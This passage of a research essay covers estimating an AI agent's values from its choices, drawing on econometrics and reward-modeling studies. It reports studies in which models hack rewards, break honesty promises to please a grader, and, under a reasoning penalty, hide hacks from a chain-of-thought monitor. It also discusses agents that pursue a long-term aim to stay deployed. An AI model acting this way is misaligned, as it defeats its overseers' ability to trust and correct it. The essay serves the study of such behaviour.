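*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) examines whether any preferences could justify a decision-maker's choices if their beliefs were accurate. It applies this analysis to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court.

Without further assumptions, the answer is always yes. A judge may care about every recorded characteristic of a defendant, or may have private information that predicts exactly who will fail to appear. Rambachan adds two restrictions:

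1. Some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the judge's beliefs about risk. Others, such as race or age, may also affect preferences.
2. There is a limit to how risky the detained defendants could have been. Nobody observes whether they would have appeared, but judges receive broadly similar cases, so the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released gives an upper bound.

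The test then checks for misrankings, which are pairs of decisions that no single risk threshold can justify. For example, a judge might release a group of defendants of whom 45% fail to appear, but detain another group of the same race and age of whom at most 30% would have failed to appear.

Rambachan's 2022 working version covers 569,256 cases and 265 judges, but he tested only the 25 busiest judges. After a correction for running 25 tests, between five and eight of them failed, depending on which characteristics were allowed to affect preferences. The headline figure of at least 20% is five of the 25. The beliefs of the judges who failed responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

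A failure could also mean that the first restriction is wrong because the judge has preferences about a characteristic that was supposed to affect only beliefs. More importantly for the payment example, an agent can pass with badly wrong beliefs. The overestimating agent doubles every probability but still ranks the payments correctly, so it would pass as easily as the accurate agent.

### Changing what an AI agent knows and can do

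A principal can run experiments on an AI agent that would be impossible with judges or radiologists. It can ask several agents to review the same payment, change one fact and ask again, and plant fraudulent payments so that the right answer is always known.

When the correct answers are known, signal detection analysis separates ability from caution. It measures ability by d′, the difference between how suspicious good and bad cases look to the chooser on average, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) found d′ values from 0.83 to 2.52 among six examiners. For the two payment agents in the table, d′ is about 2.3 and 1.3.

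The principal can also vary the agent's information and tools. Here is how four agents would handle a payment with a 30% chance of fraud, when the warning sign is in an attached invoice:

| Agent | Ordinary payment | Invoice text pasted into the message | Told that the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% threshold, accurate beliefs | Escalates | Escalates | Escalates |
| 40% threshold, doubles the risk | Escalates | Escalates | Approves |
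| 20% threshold, cannot open attachments | Approves | Escalates | Escalates |
| 40% threshold, accurate beliefs | Approves | Approves | Approves |

In ordinary use, the agent that cannot open attachments looks just like the accurate agent with the 40% threshold. A principal might conclude that both care too little about fraud, or that both overlooked the warning. The first agent needs a better tool, while the second would keep approving these payments however capable it became. The overestimating agent has the wrong aims, but its errors hide them.

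Telling the agent the probability works only if it believes the number. If the overestimating agent doubles that too, it will treat 30% as 60% and escalate. Another test is for the principal to state the costs instead. If a review costs $40 and a missed fraud costs $100, the right threshold for escalating is 40%. On an ordinary payment with a 30% chance of fraud, the accurate agent should now approve and the overestimating agent should still escalate, provided both follow the stated costs.

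The effect of more reasoning time is harder to interpret. If the agent catches more frauds when it can think longer, it may have needed the time to work out the risk. But reasoning can also change the preferences a model expresses, as it did in Kaplan's experiment on harmful training. The principal should therefore repeat the test at each reasoning setting, with the probability supplied, to see whether the threshold has moved.

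*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a related ambiguity in safety testing. An agent's behaviour may depend on features of a test because the agent generalises poorly or because it pursues different aims in different settings, and the two look the same within the test. For example, an agent that catches planted frauds but misses real ones could have either problem.

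An evaluator can take payments that the agent approved in ordinary work and ask it, in a new conversation, how likely each is to be fraudulent. If it rates them accurately, it can judge the risk, although it may not think to do so unprompted. If it rates them badly, lack of ability is the more likely explanation, unless the agent is deliberately underperforming.

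## What the estimates mean when the agent was trained on a proxy objective

A developer might train a booking agent on a proxy objective, such as raters' approval of its receipts. The agent starts that training with tendencies it learned from text. An estimate of *v* from the trained agent's choices could therefore match the principal's value of time or the value implied by the raters' scores, but under a common form of training it usually matches neither.

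### The pretrained model inside the estimate

Developers often train a language model to raise its average score while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as. Take a choice between two flights, A and B. The pretrained model picks A with probability q, and the trained agent picks it with probability p. The aim of training is to find the p that maximises

p × R_A + (1 − p) × R_B − β × [p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))].

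R_A and R_B are the scores for the two flights. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum the derivative with respect to p is zero, so

R_A − R_B = β × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))].

Rearranging gives

trained odds of A = pretrained odds of A × e^((R_A − R_B) / β).

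With more than two options, the same formula holds for every pair.

Suppose A is the slow, cheap flight and the pretrained model favours it by 4 to 1, perhaps because it has read a lot of advice on finding bargains. The raters' score is one point higher for B, the fast flight. If β is 1, the trained odds of A are 4 × e^(−1), or about 1.47, so the agent still books the slow flight about 60% of the time. A logit model fitted to its choices would give A a utility advantage of 0.39, although every reward the agent received favoured B. The result depends on the penalty:

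| β | Odds of A | How often the agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.43 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.47 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

The same thing happens to *v*. If the pretrained model's choices also follow a logit model, its coefficients and the reward's simply add up:

| | Coefficient per dollar | Coefficient per hour | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −0.02 | −0.30 | $15 |
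| Reward, divided by β | −0.01 | −0.40 | $40 |
| Trained agent | −0.03 | −0.70 | $23 |

The $23 figure correctly describes how the agent books flights, and a principal deciding whether to delegate should use it. But it is a poor guide to what the developer rewarded. This matters for fixing the problem, because the scoring rule here is fine and the remedy is more training or a weaker penalty. With a tenth of the penalty, the agent's *v* would be about $36.

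An analyst who can give the pretrained model the same menus can subtract its coefficients from the trained agent's and recover the reward's $40, without knowing β, because β cancels in the ratio. Without the pretrained model, the agent's choices can't separate the pretrained model's contribution from the reward's. For example, trained odds of 1.47 could equally come from a 4 to 1 pretrained preference for A combined with a reward that favours B, or from no pretrained preference and a reward that favours A by 0.39.

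Some evidence suggests that the pretrained contribution is large in practice. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of feedback with two training methods. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake, given how many stars the speaker thought it deserved. From the answers they estimated how much weight the model put on being informative and on being kind. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did under every combination of feedback and method. The choice of feedback shifted the estimates for both models but did not close the gap between them, as the formula predicts, because the same reward multiplies both models' odds by the same factor. But the models were trained for only one pass through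 the data, and more training might have erased the difference.

The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that many models probably finish training without using tricks that would have earned a high score, because they never tried them. If the pretrained model picks some itinerary once in a million runs, training may never sample it, and then its odds will barely change whatever its score. Subtracting the pretrained odds would then suggest that the reward neither favored nor penalized that itinerary. Training in several stages with different scores is also a problem, because the subtraction recovers only what changed between the two models the analyst compares.

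### Recovering a known reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of subtraction on language models whose training rewards they knew. They trained Llama-2-7B separately on five published reward models, networks that score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They then tried to reconstruct each reward from the answers alone.

For every prompt, they took one answer from the trained model and four from the model it started as, and fitted a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer. Under the formula, the chance that answer *i* is the right one is

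e^(R_i) ÷ (sum of e^(R_j) over the five answers),

with rewards measured in units of β. The pretrained probabilities drop out because the other four answers come from the pretrained model. What remains identifies the reward up to a constant for each prompt. An analyst could learn that the fast flight to Tokyo scored higher than the slow one, but not whether Tokyo bookings scored higher than Washington bookings.

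The reconstructed rewards ranked answers much as the originals did. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models and averaged about 0.86. The 0.89 in the abstract is the highest of the five. The reconstructed and original rewards gave the same answer the higher score in 84% to 88% of pairs.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the starting model on each reconstructed reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original trained model. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. This is weaker evidence about the reward than it seems, because a model can reproduce the behaviour without a correct reward. A method that copied the trained model's behaviour without building a separate reward did slightly better.

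The procedure estimates the proxy objective. Even a perfect reconstruction would reproduce the reward model's mistakes, and nothing in the procedure separates those mistakes from what the principal wants. To separate them, Beigi and colleagues also needed answers already labelled as reward hacking, meaning answers that score well without being good. They broke the reconstructed reward into thousands of small features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly on these answers. In models that had learned to write at length, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating a point and for adding needless caveats.

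The combined contribution of the flagged features detected hacked answers fairly well. In pairs of one hacked and one honest answer, it was higher for the hacked answer 86% to 91% of the time across the three kinds of hacking tested, compared with 68% to 72% for the original proxy score. In models that had become too cautious, retraining with a penalty on those features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

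The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. It works only after training, and it needs the starting model, which a company that rents its booking agent may be unable to get. The test also favours the method because the researchers trained the models in the way the estimator assumes, as Buchanan and Foster did when they installed risk attitudes and then recovered them.

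In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the set of rewards that fit such comparisons by concentrating on pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. In experiments on reducing toxicity, this produced more useful rewards than treating all pairs alike. Their proof that it reduces non-identifiability is less convincing. The proof requires the trained model's answer to win those pairs by some minimum margin, but multiplying a reward by a large enough number meets any margin. So if the pairs were already in the data, the requirement mostly rules out scaled-down versions of rewards that remain in the set.

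### When training removes the randomness

As β shrinks, the trained agent's choices become nearly deterministic. Many developers also train models for reasoning and agentic work with methods that reduce randomness for other reasons. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −(sum of p × log p over all possible next tokens),

which is zero when the model is certain of its next token and higher when it spreads its probability over many.

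*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If only two tokens were possible and entropy was measured with natural logarithms, the less likely token's probability would have fallen from about 5% to just over 1%. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the leading training algorithms routinely reduce entropy, and that even numerical precision affects how fast it falls.

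There is also a reason for developers to tolerate the loss. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes an earlier finding that performance R follows

R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the training run. With a positive a, the score rises as entropy falls and is highest when none is left. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adding a fixed bonus for entropy is not enough to prevent the collapse. Petrenko and colleagues do report methods that keep a model's answers diverse throughout training and improve the final result, so an analyst should measure an agent's randomness instead of assuming it is low.

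Methods that convert choice probabilities into rewards have trouble when the agent's choices have little randomness, because they need every action to have a positive probability. Suppose the agent never places a hold in 1,000 opportunities. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, so the log odds of placing a hold could be anywhere below about −5.8. The data then give only an upper bound on the total value of a hold relative to waiting, which isn't enough to estimate its reward. Adding a small number to the count, as software often does, produces an estimate that depends mostly on the number added.

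Strong training can also create preferences that nobody rewarded. *What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which training reinforces whatever has succeeded, so the model tries it more often. If two airlines earn the same score, the formula implies that the agent keeps its pretrained odds of choosing one over the other. But if the agent happens to try one airline more often early in training, it could end up booking that airline almost every time. An analyst would then see a very strong preference for that airline, even though both earned the same reward.

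To measure how random the bookings are, the analyst should repeat whole bookings and count how often the agent buys each ticket. Token entropy is not enough, because at 0.070 per token, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning will produce different text on nearly every run but may still always buy the same ticket. If the purchases never vary, the choices are perfectly separated and the analyst can only put bounds on *v*. In sequential problems, the analyst can change the rules until the agent sometimes takes the action it never took before.

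### When the proxy and the goal move together

Suppose the analyst knows both the principal's goal and the raters' scores, and wants to estimate how much weight the agent puts on each:

agent's utility = a × principal's gain + b × rater's score.

If the rater's score and the principal's gain rise and fall together in every observed choice, the data identify only a + b. Economists call this perfect collinearity. The table shows how often three agents would take the faster flight under a logit model. In the first three trips, the receipt shows everything that matters, so the rater's score equals the principal's gain. In the last trip, the cheaper flight has a nine-hour layover that the rater overlooks.

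| Gain to the principal from the faster flight | Gain in the rater's score | Weighs only the principal's gain | Weighs only the rater's score | Half weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | −1 | 88% | 27% | 62% |

The analyst could separate the agents with a few dozen bookings like the last one, but not with a million like the first three. Near-perfect collinearity is almost as bad as perfect collinearity. If the correlation between the two variables is r, the standard error of each weight in a linear regression is 1 ÷ √(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is seven times as large, so the analyst would need about 50 times as many choices for the same precision. A logit model behaves similarly.

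The same gap in the data can affect the agent during training. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This became the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the developer rewards the wrong thing. The coin agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but running to the end earned the same reward in the training levels.

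In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many conflicting cases are enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. They rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze, and varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, and in another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

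The researchers' explanation is that training never reaches a perfect score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training ends within 0.02 of the best possible average. If only 1% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that ignores the cheese in all of them lowers its average by at most 0.01, so training could end with that mouse. Choosing the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score makes mazes with the cheese elsewhere more common in training. The most advanced version of this method produced the intended behaviour at every nonzero share of such mazes that the researchers tested. But it relied on calculating the best possible score exactly. When it used estimates instead, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task.

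The experiment used small simulated worlds, so its percentages are unlikely to carry over to a language model. But it shows why, if hidden layovers were rare in training, a booking agent with good training scores could have learned to pursue the rater's score, the traveller's convenience or a mixture of the two. Hidden layovers may be just as rare in the principal's own records. If score and convenience conflict on 1% of trips, a random sample of 1,000 bookings will contain about ten such trips, so the principal should deliberately collect or construct more of them.

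### Reward, a correlate or a bundle of habits

The weights a and b describe the agent's choices. Researchers disagree about what kind of aim training produces, and the answer affects how well an estimate applies to situations beyond those observed.

One view is that an agent trained on reward comes to pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an argument by the writer Gwern that this holds for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The usual reason given is that training favours whatever scores well, and an agent that works out what the grader wants and does it will score well on flights, hotels and tasks it has never seen.

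In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects that inference. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not be about reward. If a robot earns reward for putting litter in a bin, its network was processing litter and bins at the time, so training strengthens litter-collecting. Selecting for reward also selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents selected for getting reward are also selected for reaching red objects. Some algorithms provably converge on the best policy for a reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything, which real agents don't do. Turner left open how the argument applies to models pretrained on text. Those models have learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen computations about reward.

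Mallen and Shlegeris offer an account that allows for either outcome. In their behavioural selection model, a pattern of thinking gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Several quite different motivations can do equally well by this standard:

- The agent pursues reward, or something close to it such as remaining in use.
- The agent has some long-term aim and scores well because that keeps it deployed, where it can pursue the aim.
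- The agent has a bundle of narrower drives and habits that together score well, perhaps one for each kind of reward the developer uses.

Training scores do not determine which of these motivations the agent ends up with, so that depends on other factors, such as pretraining, how simple each motivation is for a network to represent, and how quickly the agent can act on it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the effect of training to a Bayesian update on a prior. The formula for the booking agent likewise multiplies pretrained odds by an update from the reward. An intended motivation could therefore survive an imperfect reward if it started with good odds and training was not too strong.

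Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the order of events may matter more than their model allows. For example, an agent penalised early for a crude trick may never try a subtler one that would have worked. They also note that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to fit any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial explanations do. So no observation could count against the bundle explanation unless there are limits on what the bundle contains.

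For the booking agent, the views make different predictions once something changes without further training:

| What the agent pursues | It learns that raters now check layovers | It has to book trains for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| A high score from the raters | Starts avoiding long layovers | Works out what raters of train bookings would like |
| Low fares, which went with high scores | Keeps booking long layovers | Buys the cheapest ticket |
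| Nothing in particular; it has habits built up on flights | Keeps booking long layovers | May fall back on its pretrained tendencies |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test was much like the one in the middle column. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that serves the grader acts the same as one that serves the developers.

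The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents described only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so that the models could not simply imitate an example. The two parties needed opposite preferences because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

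They checked the method on copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each copy served. They then applied it to two checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. Each had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to complete a task:

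| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In log odds, the effect of the belief grew from 0.7 to 4.2. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests in which the conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks. Comparisons between parties other than the grader changed much less. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

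This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on what it thinks the grader rewards, which is hard to explain if the late checkpoint had only fixed habits. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately includes models that please the grader as a means to something else. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The late checkpoint faced that choice in the promise test. When it believed the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task uncompleted. In an example the researchers selected, a late checkpoint also ignored a user's request for an odd number because the grader rewarded even ones. These results fit Turner's description but do not show that the model would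 reliably choose this way across tasks. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that the invented documents made both checkpoints more honest in general, whichever party preferred honesty.

The checkpoints also had no safety training, and o3 is no longer a leading model, but newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of graders, and that suppressing them changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. They stress that a model may attend to graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so none of these results establishes what a booking agent would do.

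If a booking agent does respond to its beliefs about raters, it has no single *v*. It might choose as if an hour were worth $15 when it believes raters overlook layovers, and $40 when it believes they check them. Both estimates could be precise and pass every consistency test. A principal should therefore record what the agent had reason to believe about its scoring when it made the choices, and estimate *v* again if that changes.

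## Agents that are still learning or are retrained on the results

The methods so far mostly assume that an agent's choices, which may be noisy, come from a rule that stays the same. If the agent is still learning which actions lead to good outcomes, its early mistakes look like preferences. And when a developer retrains an agent on the results of a test, the principal's measurements affect the next agent the principal has to measure.

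### Choices that have not settled

Suppose a company lets its booking agent buy a lounge pass on each of 100 trips. The pass costs 4 points on 50 trips and 8 points on the other 50. The agent buys it on all 50 trips at 4 points and on 10 of the 50 trips at 8 points.

Suppose also that the pass is worth 6 points to the agent, which could learn this only by trying it. The agent bought the first ten passes offered at 8 points, lost points on them and stopped buying. An analyst who assumes that all 100 choices were optimal must conclude that the pass is worth exactly 8 points to the agent, because only an indifferent agent would both buy and refuse at the same price. A logit model fitted to the same record also gives a value of 8 or slightly less.

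The analyst could drop the early trips. The remaining choices put the value between 4 and 8, which is correct. But the analyst would have to know when the agent stopped learning, and if prices and routes keep changing, the agent may never stop.

Economists have the same problem when they estimate bidders' values from auction bids. Their standard methods assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy is the best response to everyone else's, and infer the values that would make the observed bids best responses. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that a bidder does nearly as well as the best fixed bid would have done.

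### The values that keep regret low

In learning theory, regret is how much worse a sequence of choices did than the best fixed rule in hindsight. A record has regret of at most ε if, for every fixed rule b′,

average payoff from the actual choices ≥ average payoff from following b′ throughout − ε.

The payoff depends on the unknown value *v*, so the condition holds only for some values. Nekipelov and colleagues define the rationalizable set as all pairs (*v*, ε) that satisfy the condition.

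For a buyer whose payoff is value minus price, the condition becomes

*v* × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

where ΔP is the extra number of purchases per round under rule b′, and ΔC is the extra spending. A rule that buys more than the agent did gives an upper limit on *v*, since the agent passed those purchases up. A rule that buys less gives a lower limit.

In the lounge example, the natural fixed rules have the form "buy if the price is at most *p*". With only two prices, there are three different rules:

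| Fixed rule | Extra purchases per trip | Extra spending per trip | Limit on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | −0.6 | −2.8 | At least (2.8 − ε) ÷ 0.6 |
| Buy only at 4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | At least 8 − 10ε |
| Always buy | 0.4 | 3.2 | At most 8 + 2.5ε |

With zero regret, the value must be exactly 8, as the equilibrium reasoning implied. If average regret can be as high as 0.2 points per trip, any value from 6 to 8.5 fits. An agent that valued the pass at 6 would have lost 2 points on each of ten purchases, and one that valued it at 8.5 would have missed a gain of half a point on each of 40 trips. Either way, total regret is 20 points over 100 trips. The range extends further below 8 than above it because a value below 8 implies regret on only ten trips, compared with 40 for a value above 8.

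The analyst has to choose ε and can only partly base the choice on the data. If no value satisfies all the limits, ε is too small. A larger ε always allows more values, but how large it should be depends on how well the agent learns, which the analyst may not know.

In an auction the analyst usually has to estimate ΔP and ΔC from a sample. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that, with N sampled auctions, the distance between the estimated set and the true one shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

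(log N ÷ N)^(γ / (2γ + 1)),

where γ is larger when the relationship between extra clicks and extra cost is smoother. In the least smooth case they highlight, γ is 1 and the exponent is 1/3. Going from a thousand auctions to a million then cuts this limit on the error by a factor of about eight. The comparable figure for an estimator that assumes equilibrium is ten, so the weaker assumption costs little precision. More data do not narrow the true set, however. With ε at 0.2, the answer for the lounge pass would still be 6 to 8.5.

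Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of bids from nine advertiser accounts on Bing. They chose accounts that changed their bids very often, sometimes several times an hour, and so were probably using algorithms. For each advertisement, they estimated the value of a click as the value at which the advertiser's regret would be smallest relative to its payoff.

On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value. Economists call this bid shading, and it isn't necessarily a mistake, because a lower bid in these auctions can win a lower position on the page at a price low enough to more than make up for the lost clicks.

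For about 30% of the advertisements, some value made regret almost zero. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which suggests that the bidding algorithms were still learning. An equilibrium method would have assumed that all of these bids had already settled.

### Tests with known values

Nobody outside those companies knew what a click was worth to them, so the 60% figure is hard to check. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment in which the researchers had set the value of a click to each player. The 120 participants bid in groups of five for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half of the groups used the generalised second-price rule, the payment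 rule common among search engines, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best.

The bids never settled under either rule, and players changed them more often over time. Even so, the regret-based estimates were about as good as the equilibrium ones. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, both kinds of estimate had a typical error of 23.4% of the true value. Under the second-price rule, the error was 25.5% for the regret method and 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant.

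The low-regret assumption failed for some players. Those with the lowest value lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest lost less than 6%. The values were assigned at random, so the players' characters do not explain the difference. A sensible player with such a low value usually ends up in the worst position, and Nisan and Noti suggest that people found this frustrating and kept trying to win. Their overbidding led the method to overestimate their values by 37% on average under the second-price rule. A longer record would not have helped, because these players continued to overbid.

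In a companion paper, Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, stopped looking for the single value with the lowest regret. They instead took an average over all possible values, giving each one the weight

e^(−λ × regret).

For the lounge pass, regret rises slowly as the value falls below 8 and quickly as it rises above 8, so the average lies below 8. With a λ of 5, a value loses about two-thirds of its weight for every 0.2 points of regret. If every value from 0 to 20 is equally likely beforehand, the estimate is about 7, which is closer than 8 to the agent's true value of 6.

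The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for the auctions, in coins, and for a separate set of simple two-player games, in units of payoff:

| Method | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions | Second-price auctions | Two-player games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.5 | 9.7 and 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Lowest regret | 6.3 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Weighted by regret | 4.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

An analyst who ignored the auction bids and guessed 33 coins for everyone would have a typical error of 8.5 coins if the five values were equally common. In the second-price auctions, both equilibrium methods did worse than this, and the lowest-regret method did only slightly better. The weighted average did much better, though some of its advantage may come from averaging, which pulls estimates towards the middle of the range.

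*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) later used the two-player games to compare the weighted average with four methods that build in known human biases. Estimates from the four methods were very close to the true value more often, but they also had more large errors, so the weighted average had the lower mean squared error. An AI agent may have biases other than the human ones these methods assume.

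### Predicting without settling the value

A principal may care less about estimating an agent's values than about predicting what it will do next. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm for this prediction in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*. At each step, the algorithm keeps every set of values consistent with the agent's past actions and an assumed limit on its regret, then predicts the action that is best under the largest share of those sets.

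Suppose the next lounge pass costs 7 points. The remaining values run from 6 to 8.5, and 60% of that range lies above 7, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will buy it. If the agent refuses, the algorithm drops the values that no longer fit the record.

Alaei and colleagues prove that following these predictions for T rounds would cost the agent at most a constant times

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T,

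where k is the number of options and f(T) is the limit on the agent's own total regret. Here regret is relative to the best action in each round, a stricter standard than the best fixed rule. The guarantee is loose for short records, since k⁴ is already 10,000 for ten options. It also counts errors in the agent's payoff, so a wrong prediction costs almost nothing when the agent is nearly indifferent. The principal might not be indifferent at all. If an agent hardly cares whether a layover lasts two hours or nine, the algorithm could mispredict the layover every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

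### Whose payoff the learning follows

Regret is always measured against some payoff, and for an AI agent the relevant payoff is the one its learning responds to. Suppose the booking agent keeps notes on how raters scored its earlier receipts and adjusts its purchases accordingly. If it learns well, its regret will be low when measured in raters' scores. The analyst then recovers the value of a lounge pass to the raters, and that estimate can be exactly right even if a pass is worth a very different amount to the company.

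The lounge record shows how hard it can be to distinguish slow learning from learning the wrong value. Suppose the pass is worth 6 points to the company and 8 to the raters, both within the range from 6 to 8.5. The totals fit equally well an agent that was slow to learn the company's value and one that learned the raters' value at once and was then indifferent at a price of 8. The order of the purchases would help, although average regret doesn't depend on it. The slow learner's ten purchases at 8 points come at the start, whereas the indifferent agent's would probably be scattered throughout.

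The assumption also requires the agent to be learning. An agent that starts every trip with the same weights and an empty context can't use its experience on one trip to reduce its regret on the next. Its earlier training may have made it good at similar tasks, but relying on that requires a separate assumption about how well the training matched these trips. An ordinary choice model suits such an agent better.

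A very capable agent raises a different difficulty, because a bidder who times its bids well can beat every fixed bid and so have negative regret. None of the 60 people in Nisan and Noti's second-price auctions managed this, but an AI bidder might. A range of values would then meet the standard of zero regret, instead of only one.

### Acting on a measurement

An agent can change through its own experience, but a developer can also change it deliberately, often in response to what the principal measured. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two warnings from economics that apply here. According to the Lucas critique (Robert Lucas, 1976), patterns in past data can change when policy changes, because people respond to the new policy. According to Goodhart's law (named after Charles Goodhart, 1975), a measure stops being a good one once it becomes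 a target.

Both describe cases where someone wrongly assumes that a relationship in the data will stay the same after they act on it. A lender might find that people who make many phone calls repay their loans. If the lender starts giving larger loans to frequent callers, people who want larger loans will make more calls, and the number of calls will no longer predict repayment as well.

Economists usually respond to the Lucas critique by estimating preferences, as in the study of Danish car buyers, because they expect preferences to survive a change of policy better than habits do. Retraining undermines this approach because the developer changes the preferences themselves. An estimate of *v* from one version of a booking agent can support predictions about new fares but is only weak evidence about the next version.

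Goodhart's law applies when the developer trains on the estimate. Suppose a principal values an hour at $40, but tests with two-flight menus suggest that the agent values it at $25, and full searches give about the same estimate. The developer then rewards the agent for choosing from such menus as if an hour were worth $40, and the next menu test gives $40. Training may have changed how the agent values time everywhere, or it may have only taught the agent how to answer two-flight menus. The principal can't tell which from the menus, and their earlier agreement with full searches is no longer a reason to trust them.

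### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

With the penalty, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore have concluded that the penalty worked.

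If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have reported fewer hacks, while the number it missed roughly quadrupled.

The passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* also describes a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall. But these results come from one small run, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

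A principal could easily cause the same problem with a booking agent. If the principal finds remarks such as "the rater won't notice the layover" in the agent's reasoning and asks the developer to train them away, the agent may stop making the remarks but keep booking the layovers. It is safer to train on the bookings and use the reasoning to find out what is wrong.

### Choosing the best of twenty versions

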